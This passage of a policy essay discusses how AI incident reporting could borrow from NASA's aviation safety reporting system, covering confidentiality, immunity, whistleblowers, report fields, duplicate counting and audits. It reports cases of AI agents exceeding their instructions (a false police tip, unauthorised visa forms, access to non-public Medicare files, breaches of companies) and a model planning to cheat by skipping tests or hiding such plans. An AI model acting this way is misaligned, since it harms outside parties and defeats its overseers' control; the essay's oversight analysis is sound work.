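On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned only its own pilots.

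The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised to waive some penalties for people who reported. Pilots and others in aviation still distrusted the programme because the FAA could also discipline them, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* by William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced it. The FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to receive and analyse the reports instead, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

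A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a form. Its top section, the identification strip, gives the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps:

1. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
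2. They combine reports about the same event into one record, and may telephone the pilot with questions.
3. They return the identification strip to the pilot as proof of filing, and remove all other identifying data.
4. They code the reports that merit further analysis, add them to a public database and destroy the originals.

NASA does not keep a copy of the strip, and its staff also delete the names of companies. However, NASA sends reports of accidents and crimes, with names, to the FAA and to accident investigators or the Justice Department. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

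Pilots who report get two kinds of immunity. Under use immunity, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to take action against them. Under transactional immunity, the FAA waives the penalty for the violation itself, even if it learned of the violation from another source, such as a controller. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

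- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known of it.

*NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Gilbert, 2007) explained that the waiver protects only the person named on the strip, so a captain cannot file on behalf of a first officer. In 1979 the FAA narrowed the waiver but put use immunity into a binding regulation. Reynard thought a reporting system might work without transactional immunity, but he considered use immunity essential.

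NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and by April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. Anyone can search selected reports in NASA's *ASRS Database Online*.

The FAA nevertheless warns that people generally should not use these reports to identify trends or compare groups. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. These counts do not show which group makes more mistakes, because the groups differ in size, work and willingness to report. NASA also does not verify the reports, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, so it is also a poor basis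 for counting.

Changes in the number of reports over time are just as ambiguous. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had also grounded much of the world's air traffic. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) described how a new reporting programme for air traffic controllers led them to file far more reports than before. AIN (2025) reported that after a separate programme recorded a decline in 2025, the foundation behind the figures cautioned that fewer employees might be taking part.

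### When the reporter is a company

NASA's reporting system for pilots suits AI near misses and control incidents that hurt nobody. Developers could report these to a neutral body, which could telephone them with questions and send out alerts. But the aviation system excludes accidents, and most of the triggers in California's and New York's laws require a death or an injury. A body that copied NASA's system would therefore have to hand over reports of most of the events that those states now make reportable, with the company's name attached.

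Removing names from a report protects the pilot who filed it, because hundreds of thousands of other pilots could have written it. But there are so few frontier AI developers that a competitor will often be able to guess which one filed a report from its description of the model, the task and the damage.

The immunity would need changes too. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to suspend, but an AI regulator cannot promise that a developer's customers won't sue. The five-year condition suits a person who seldom breaks a rule, whereas a developer running a million agents might well commit one violation in five years and then have no waiver for the next. It would make more sense to withhold the waiver only if the developer had already reported the same fault and failed to fix it. The word "inadvertent" would also need a definition, since one engineer may have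 known about a danger that the company's managers did not.

These protections are easier to extend to a developer's employees. An engineer could report an incident confidentially, as a pilot does, and receive proof of the report. But if only four people had seen the agent's logs, the employer could guess who had reported it. The neutral body would have to withhold technical details that only those four knew, or wait until more people had learned of the event.

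Wei and Heim doubt that the model will transfer easily to AI. Competition discourages developers from sharing information, and the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes barely exist in AI companies. Few railway companies joined NASA's similar system, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Involving developers in the design could help, as it did in aviation, and so could showing them results. People who report to NASA receive a thank-you letter and a safety newsletter, and Reynard expected most of them to stop reporting if they saw nothing come of it.

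### Who should hold the reports

A regulator that receives a report can demand more information and order the company to fix the problem. A body without those powers depends on cooperation, but companies have less to fear from it. The FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that a separate body should hold the reports, because the FAA's own promise of leniency was not enough to win trust. Wei and Heim add that regulators may not want to receive reports that make them look bad. But they also cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report to a regulator, especially one that can act on the reports.

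*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that a government body receiving reports needs information security, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. In the United States, these qualities are so far split among several bodies. New York's financial regulator has authority over developers but is new to AI. NIST, which receives voluntary reports under the federal practices of October 2026, has the technical expertise but doesn't regulate developers. In the same month, according to Hoefer, the White House put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing another process for developers to report incidents. The Pentagon also buys AI from some of these developers, so a company might worry that it would lose a contract if it reported honestly.

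Separate bodies can collect mandatory and voluntary reports. In aviation, people who report voluntarily to NASA must still file any report that the law requires. Reynard argued that mandatory systems may collect more reports but that these tend to be superficial, while volunteers explain why something happened. When he wrote, more than 70% of the reports NASA had received described human errors, often the reporter's own. Reynard was defending a system he ran, and he did not measure the quality of mandatory reports. Still, few companies would volunteer so much about their own mistakes to a regulator.

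A voluntary system alone would miss many incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers with a legal duty to report submitted 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database. For AI, governments could require companies to report severe events to a regulator, and let a separate body collect near misses from companies and confidential accounts from their employees. The law would have to specify that reporting to the confidential body does not satisfy the duty to report to the regulator. Otherwise a developer could send its most damaging incidents to the confidential body and claim protection for them.

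The confidential body would also need funding that does not make it dependent on the regulator. The FAA pays most of the cost of NASA's system, but NASA pays for the system's director, which is meant to ensure independence, according to slides from NASA (2017).

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour shields those who report promptly and in good faith from some penalties or some legal uses of the report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of the paper by Kolt and colleagues, recommends pairing safe harbours with penalties for companies that misreport deliberately or through negligence. People seem to care about such protection. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit, though the survey did not record how many later reported.

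The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious cyber incidents to the federal government. Nobody may use the report, or any draft that the company wrote solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. This protection does not cover records that the company kept for other reasons.

Under a similar rule for AI, the developer whose agent deleted the customer records could write in its report that its engineers had underestimated the fault. The customers' lawyers could not quote that sentence, but they could still demand the agent's logs and the emails engineers sent before the deletion. The customers would keep most of their case, and officials would get a more candid explanation.

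Waiving penalties is harder to justify when the report is mandatory, because the company would be getting leniency for doing what the law already required. A waiver is more reasonable for near misses that the company did not have to disclose. Even then, the waiver should end if the company leaves out facts it knew, or hears of the same fault repeatedly and does nothing.

Reports made under California's SB 53 have much weaker protection than a pilot's report to NASA. The law lets the attorney general and the state's emergency office share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The attorney general, who may see the reports, can also sue developers under SB 53.

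### Whistleblowers

An employee who believes a developer has hidden an incident needs someone to investigate and protection from the developer. NASA describes its reporting system as meant for learning, not whistleblowing, and its analysts may not contact other people to check a reporter's account.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that it has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment,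 the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

These protections might not have helped an employee who wanted to disclose the Hugging Face breach. The breach fell below California's reporting threshold, so OpenAI would not have broken the law by failing to report it, and the employee would have had to argue instead that the breach revealed a danger of catastrophe. An engineer in a sales team might not have been covered, even after seeing the logs. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they have reason to believe that someone broke a law or regulation.

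New York's general whistleblower law protects current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors and job applicants. They may report to an authority without first complaining inside the company. Both approaches suit AI development better than protecting only listed safety staff, because the person who notices an agent misbehaving may work for a supplier or a testing firm.

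### Who can read the reports

Californians cannot use the state's Public Records Act to obtain incident reports, reports from employees, or developers' summaries of the risks of internal use, because the California Legislature exempted all three. The exemption covers the state's copies and would not by itself prevent a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copies in a lawsuit.

The public will instead have to rely on the emergency office's anonymised annual summary. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due to the legislature on 1 January 2027. It will cover incidents the office has reviewed, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

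New York's general Freedom of Information Law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets, commercial information whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position, and records whose release would endanger the security of computer systems. Those exemptions would cover many of the sensitive parts of an incident report, but they would be a weaker basis for withholding the date of the incident or the type of harm.

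The EU's AI Act requires the AI Office and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Anyone in the EU may request documents from the Commission, which can refuse if publication would harm a company's commercial interests but must release them if there is an overriding public interest. A journalist investigating a dangerous model can therefore make a public-interest argument that is not available under California's exemption. The public-interest test does not apply if the Commission refuses on grounds of public security or personal privacy.

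### How an anonymous total can identify a company

Suppose only two developers file reports in California in a year. Developer A files three, Developer B files five, and the state publishes the total of eight. Each developer can subtract its own count from the total to learn the other's. The public can't work out the individual counts, but each developer most wants to hide its number from its competitor. A total of zero shows everyone that no developer filed a report.

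Adding a third developer to the total prevents this, because A can then work out only the combined count of the other two. But a total can still reveal roughly how many reports a large contributor filed. If five developers file 20, 6, 1, 1 and 0 reports, the total is 28. The developer that filed six knows that the other four filed 22 between them, so the largest filed at most 22, close to the true figure of 20. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest one's figure this closely.

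A distinctive incident can also identify the company that reported it, however many companies file. Suppose a summary covering five developers includes one case in which an agent changed a hospital's records, and a local newspaper has already named the hospital and the developer. Readers can match the two accounts, and if the summary adds that the model had deceived its developer, they learn something about that company that the newspaper did not report. Readers are more likely to make such a match when the state publishes more details about each incident.

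Coarser categories help with both problems. If California published "six to ten reports" instead of eight, developer A could conclude only that B had filed between three and seven. The hospital case could appear under "harm to health" without the date or the type of building. But readers would miss a rise from six reports to ten, and engineers at other hospitals would not recognise a danger to their own systems.

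Delaying publication gives companies time to fix weaknesses, and the information becomes less valuable to competitors once newer models have replaced the one in the report. Delay does not stop a developer from subtracting its own count from a published total to infer what others reported, because it still knows its own count a year later.

Tiered access gives different readers different amounts of information. Kolt and colleagues would give governments all of it, including details of how developers train their models. Other developers and independent experts would see only the material on risks, incidents and safeguards. A developer could receive this material only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to join. The division is not always clear, because a technique for making a model safer may also be a trade secret. Tiered access can also make identification easier, because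 the developers given access know enough to recognise one another's cases. Independent experts would be a safer first audience for detailed records, provided that they could keep the records secure and had no ties to a competitor.

### The case for publication

A confidential reporting system can give companies another way to keep failures from the public. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to avoid disclosing product defects. Outsiders can also learn little about the Frontier Model Forum's private channel. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of the channel's implementation and use as unclear.

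Outsiders cannot check a secret register the way they could check the public list of clinical trials. If California's emergency office misclassified a report or forgot to follow it up, an annual total would not reveal the mistake. A hospital choosing between two AI agents could not learn from the total which one had caused injuries.

Confidentiality should never delay a warning to the people affected by an incident, who need information sooner than any of these readers. According to Hoefer, Anthropic's model sent its false report of a killing to Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company did not discover this until late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before the company knew. But if it had then filed only a confidential report with a state office, the police could have continued to treat the false report as genuine.

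Regulators in other industries publish more than AI laws provide for. The US road safety regulator names the companies in its data on crashes involving automated vehicles, although companies can ask it to withhold their crash descriptions as confidential business information. The US drug regulator names the manufacturer in its public database of medical device reports but withholds the identities of the patient and the person who reported. Both agencies protect individuals and some business details while naming the company.

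AI regulators could do the same for incidents that harm outsiders or reach their systems. Those events are difficult to anonymise, and a company with a legal duty to report them risks a penalty if it stays silent to avoid publicity. The regulator could name the company and the model once the victims had been able to protect themselves, and publish the technical account once developers had fixed the weakness. It depends on companies and employees to volunteer what they know about near misses, so for those it could publish the lesson without naming the company.

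## Keeping the incident database complete and consistent

An authority can learn from incident reports, published or confidential, only if companies record the right facts in a form that officials can compare. Officials also need to recognise when two reports describe the same event, and to estimate how many events went unreported.

### What to put in a report

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a report of an invented sighting connected with an unsolved murder. The model was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) describes a separate case in which Anthropic had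 told the same model to fill in a form without submitting it. The model submitted the form because it wrongly expected another confirmation page.

In both cases, an outsider would have seen a model submit a form. But a gap in the instructions made the first submission possible, while in the second case the model crossed a limit that Anthropic had set. An official can't classify either case without knowing the instructions.

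Several groups have proposed standard fields for incident reports. In *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), CSET's Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase ask for the type of event, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) has 29 criteria, most of them optional. Both frameworks are meant to cover every kind of AI system, so they are more useful for describing harm than for reconstructing what an agent did.

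*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an ambiguous task or more access than the task requires. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. One incident can have all three. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending customer data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and the developer's weak filter is a system factor. The developer can improve the filter, and the company running the agent can block the page.

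The table combines these proposals into eight fields and fills them in for the Philadelphia tip.

| Field | What to record | The false tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What the agent did, to whom and when | Sent an invented sighting to a police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026 |
| System and version | Model, version and register identifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Context | The task and setting | Automated test on randomly selected web pages |
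| Permissions | Tools, accounts and limits | Live web access; no logins, purchases or personal data; no rule on forms |
| Logs | Where the records are and who holds them | Anthropic's transcript; the police website's record of the submission |
| Harm | Actual and possible harm, with severity | A spam filter stopped the tip before investigators saw it |
| Cause | System, contextual and cognitive factors | Incomplete instructions; the model invented content for an example task |
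| Remedy | What the company changed | Stopped the test; cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations |

The public databases lack several of these fields. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC had a field for the system's version or the cause of the incident. Their 30-field schema adds both, along with severity, but the only date it includes is the date of the incident. An authority also needs the date of discovery and the dates when the developer told those affected and when the public heard. California and New York do not ask for the date of discovery either.

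Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what companies should include in an incident report and what they should keep and hand over if investigators ask, such as full activity logs, which may contain customers' private data. An agent's written reasoning can also be useful evidence. In one OpenAI evaluation, it contained a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising a model for writing down such plans can lead it to hide them, so investigators should check the reasoning against logs of what the agent did.

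### Staged reports, identifiers and duplicates

The cause of an incident is often the last field a developer can complete on a report form. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and the company later concluded that the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. If a form had required a single cause on the first day, OpenAI would have had to guess.

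A developer that finishes its investigation before reporting an incident leaves the people affected unprepared. One of OpenAI's models reached non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June 2026, and the company told the government in September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Under the phased reporting duty that Wei and Heim suggest, OpenAI could have limited its first notice to what the model reached, when, and whom to call.

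On 16 September, OpenAI adopted something similar for its public reports. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) describes a framework that lets the company publish before it has settled the cause or the remedy. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. None of the six reports OpenAI published with the framework covered the Medicare case, although the company had known about it for about a month.

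When several organisations report the same event, the authority has to avoid counting it more than once. OpenAI, the agency that runs the website and Australia's cyber security centre could each have filed a report on the Medicare breach. If the first to report received a case number and passed it to the others, officials could match the reports at once. Otherwise they would have to compare dates, models and affected organisations, and decide doubtful cases by hand. They should keep the original reports after merging them, so they can separate events they combined by mistake.

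Public accounts often lack the details needed to match reports of the same incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request. In one case, a model submitted a real government form after a practice version failed to open. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not identify the agency that received the form, so readers can't tell whether this submission was one of the 20 visa applications the State Department received. With a shared case number, officials could settle the question without naming the agency in public.

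Officials also need a rule for counting incidents. The 20 visa forms could be one incident if officials count by the company and department involved, two if they count by the month in which the model sent them, or 20 if they count each form. A workable rule would be to count one incident for each combination of affected organisation and underlying fault, and to record the number of actions separately. Anthropic's breaches of three organisations in its cybersecurity tests would then count as three incidents, and the visa forms would count as one or two, depending on whether the same fault caused them all.

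### Agreement between coders

Two officials can read the same report and classify it differently. The percentage of reports on which they agree can be misleading when most reports belong in one category. Suppose two officials each label 10 of 100 reports as severe, and five of these are the same reports. They also agree that 85 reports are not severe, so they agree on 90%. But if each had chosen their 10 severe reports at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average.

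Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

- kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these officials are much less consistent than one would think from the 90% figure.

Aviation researchers have measured how well raters agree when using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which classifies the causes of accidents, from pilot error to management decisions. Its designers, Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, reported a kappa of about 0.71 in a 2001 study of airline accidents. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a version adapted for the Australian Defence Force and found agreement too low to rely on. A scheme that works well for its designers may work poorly for others, so an AI authority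 should test its categories on the officials who will use them.

Coders can get even the most obvious category wrong. Lalani and colleagues (2021) estimated that about 23% of medical device reports to the FDA in which a patient had died were filed under a category other than death. People who run AI incident databases must also decide what counts as an AI incident. Agarwal and Nene object to AIAAIC's listing of smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI application caused the pollution.

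An authority can reduce disagreements over how to code reports by writing a manual with borderline examples and having two officials code the same random sample of reports each quarter. It should publish the kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) for each field, since officials might agree closely on an incident's date but hardly at all on its cause. If it changes a definition, it should recode the older reports or mark the year of the change.

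### Incidents that developers found months later

Developers disclosed the incidents below in autumn 2026. Most of the dates come from the developers or the governments affected.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication | From event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 81 days |
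| 19 visa forms | August 2025 or August 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October | 13–14 months, or 5–10 weeks |
| One visa form | May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 4–5 months |
| Medicare statistics website | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | 84 days |
| Gemini at three companies | May 2026 | Not given | Not given | About September | Not given |

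Sources disagree on the year the model submitted the 19 visa forms. A State Department official gave August 2025, according to PJ Media, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates all 20 applications to 2026. If the official is right, the forms went unnoticed for more than a year. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to a White House statement reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

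Sources also often disagree on smaller details such as dates. Philadelphia police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, but ITmedia gives 8 October. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the Medicare access to 19 June because it was already the next day in Australia. A report form should therefore ask for the time zone and source of each date.

The evidence for the Gemini row is weaker. It comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. He wrote that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, but he did not say when Google found out.

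Most of the delay in the Philadelphia and Medicare cases came before the developer discovered the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and nine more to tell the police. Judging by documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare access and at least 29 more to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay in reporting to "validating and investigating the facts". If a law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have been told after about 58 days instead of 84, but Philadelphia would have been told after 75 days instead of 81.

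Neither the police nor the Australian government discovered what had happened. The police website's spam filter blocked the tip, but nobody knew that an AI model had written it. OpenAI and Anthropic found these cases by searching old records after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the start of its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the breach. Anthropic looked first at cybersecurity tests and later at other tests in which its models could reach the internet. Many detection dates fall in the same few months because that was when the companies looked.

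Developers can find incidents sooner. One of the six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September took place on 15 May, and the company found it ten days later. Another dated from 18 July, and OpenAI found it after 22 days. But the public heard about the May case 114 days after OpenAI found it, so most of the delay came between discovery and publication.

The recipient of a notice can also cause delays. OpenAI sent its notice to a public Services Australia mailbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the access, according to Bot Mutiny. Logs are typically kept for 90 days, according to the TechRadar article. An agency that did this would have deleted its record of the access before asking for details.

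### Estimating how many reports are missing

Many other incidents may never have become public. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, according to News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relayed a report by Axios. The Mitiga executive counted about 30 accounts that four developers had disclosed between July and October, and more than 80 in his own tally. These numbers can't be used to calculate what share of incidents never became public, because the tens of thousands include failed attempts and tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and the tally of more than 80 includes the developers' own accounts.

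Officials could better estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two separate lists of the same kind of incident. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and then counts the marked fish in a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the lake.

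Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders such as researchers and affected companies find 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The outsiders found 12 of the developers' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all incidents, their 30 finds imply a total of 100:

- estimated total: 40 × 30 / 12 = 100
- incidents on at least one list: 40 + 30 − 12 = 58
- incidents on neither list: 100 − 58 = 42

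The estimate is rough because there are so few matches. A standard 95% interval runs from about 65 to 129 incidents. Errors in matching duplicates also change the estimate. If officials miss three of the 12 matches, the estimated total rises to 133.

A larger problem is that the lists are rarely independent. Outsiders may find an incident because a developer announced it. If they found four of the 12 shared incidents this way, removing those four leaves 26 incidents on their list, eight of them shared, and the estimate becomes 40 × 26 / 8 = 130. The original estimate of 100 was too low because copying had increased the overlap. Spectacular incidents also increase the overlap, and so lower the estimate, because everyone notices them.

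Bias can also come from incidents that one group cannot see. Suppose ten of the developers' 40 reports concern internal incidents that never touched an outside system. Outsiders could not have found these, so officials should leave them out of the calculation, which gives 30 × 30 / 12 = 75 external incidents. The first estimate of 100 is correct only if developers reported 40% of internal incidents, as they did of external ones, which would mean there were 25 internal incidents. If they reported only 10%, there were 100 internal incidents and 175 altogether. Officials cannot tell which is true from outsiders' lists, so they need evidence from inside the companies.

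Rosenman and colleagues (2006) used the method on another compulsory system, comparing official figures on work-related injuries and illnesses in Michigan with several other sources, including workers' compensation claims. They found that the national surveillance system missed 61% of the cases, or 68% after a capture-recapture adjustment, even though employers were legally required to keep injury records.

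### What happened with reports on medical devices

The FDA's database of medical device problems, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), is a useful precedent because it includes reports on devices that use AI. Manufacturers must generally report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning that their device may have contributed to it. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA warns against using the database to calculate how often problems occur, because it contains incomplete and duplicate reports and no count of the devices in use.

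*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports in the FDA's MAUDE database about roughly 950 devices with AI functions that the agency authorised between 2010 and 2023. The great majority of reports concerned a handful of devices. The others may have been safe, or doctors may not have realised that software caused the wrong results they saw. Reporters often left fields blank, and the form had no good place for problems particular to AI, such as a model becoming less accurate as its patients come to differ from those in its training data. An AI authority that copied this form along with MAUDE's legal duty to report could still learn little.

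Late reports are common in MAUDE too. Everhart and colleagues (2025) studied more than four million manufacturers' reports and found that the FDA had received 71% within 30 days and about 9% after more than 180 days. Around 15% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time. An online form could prevent most of these gaps by requiring a valid date, as long as reporters could mark it as an estimate.

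For about 20 years the FDA also let some manufacturers report familiar problems in summaries that did not appear in its public database, MAUDE, so doctors who searched it for a device's record did not see them. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released records of more than five million of these events. If AI developers send some reports to a confidential body, the regulator should at least publish how many reports that body holds.

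### When silence is cheaper

A developer deciding whether to hide an incident can compare the cost of reporting it with the expected cost of staying silent. If the chance of discovery is 30% and the penalty is $1 million, the expected fine is $300,000. The 30% could be estimated from the capture-recapture example, in which outsiders found 30 of an estimated 100 incidents.

Reporting has costs of its own. After OpenAI notified Australia, the government began to examine whether the company had broken the law, according to ITPro. Suppose a report would cost a developer $500,000 in legal fees and lost customers. If someone discovers an incident that the developer hid, it pays that amount as well as the fine:

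- cost of reporting: $500,000
- expected cost of silence: 0.30 × ($1,000,000 + $500,000) = $450,000

Staying silent about an incident costs slightly less than reporting it. A legislature could reverse this by raising the fine above about $1.17 million or by making discovery more likely. If audits doubled the chance of discovery to 60%, the expected cost of silence would be $900,000 with the fine unchanged. A safe harbour would also help, by lowering the cost of reporting.

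A developer that routinely hides incidents is also more likely to be caught. If each of ten hidden incidents has an independent 30% chance of discovery, the chance that someone finds at least one is 97%. That discovery would probably lead officials to search for the rest. Companies also care about their reputations, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents they had no clear legal duty to report.

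Fines do not help when a developer doesn't know about an incident, and higher fines for late reporting give developers more reason not to search their records. The law would therefore need to require developers to monitor their agents and review the results, and to penalise those that don't.

### Audits, logs and outside reports

An audit can show whether a developer reports what it finds. The auditor would take a random sample of events that the developer's monitoring flagged but the developer did not report, and decide which ones it should have reported. If the auditor reads 300 and finds none that should have been reported, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 missing reports among 10,000 unreported events. Auditors should therefore sample more heavily from the events most likely to matter, such as those in which an agent reached another organisation's systems.

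Auditors should also look beyond what the monitoring flagged. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a platform on which contractors chatted with its models had lacked its usual filters for biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's February risk report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that there were other unknown problems. An auditor who had sampled only the systems in that report would have missed the gap.

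Anthropic has since given METR wide access to investigate its cybersecurity incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. This arrangement is closer to a proper audit than a review of documents the company selects, but it is voluntary, and a developer with more to hide would be less likely to agree to it.

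Requiring companies to keep logs costs less than requiring audits, and auditors cannot work without the logs. The EU AI Act will require providers and business users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the Philadelphia and Medicare cases and for the visa form of May 2026, but not for the other 19 forms if the model submitted them in August 2025. A year would be safer for agents that can reach outside systems. A company that discovers an incident should also stop deleting related records. Keeping logs longer makes a leak of customers' data more damaging, so companies could keep records of an agent's actions for longer than the full text of its conversations.

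Affected organisations need to keep logs too, because theirs are independent of the developer's. The TechRadar article argues that they should store these logs where an agent cannot alter them, and verify any account the agent gives of its own actions. A developer can see which command its agent sent, but often only the organisation that received the command can see what it changed.

Third parties can report incidents that a developer missed or chose not to disclose. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that appeared to be connected to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate failure on its contractor platforms. Such reports provide the second list of incidents that capture-recapture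 needs, although outsiders often cannot prove whose agent they saw.

Legislators should start with the duty to keep logs, since auditors and outside researchers can learn little about an incident whose records no longer exist. An authority should also publish a contact that staff monitor around the clock, and keep a directory of similar contacts at public agencies and large companies. A developer that finds its agent in someone else's system would then know whom to call.

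## Investigating reports and acting on them

After a report arrives, someone has to judge how urgent it is, secure the evidence, find out why the event happened and check that the developer fixes the cause. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is the best worked example, because two teams published inquiries into it on 26 August.

### Triage

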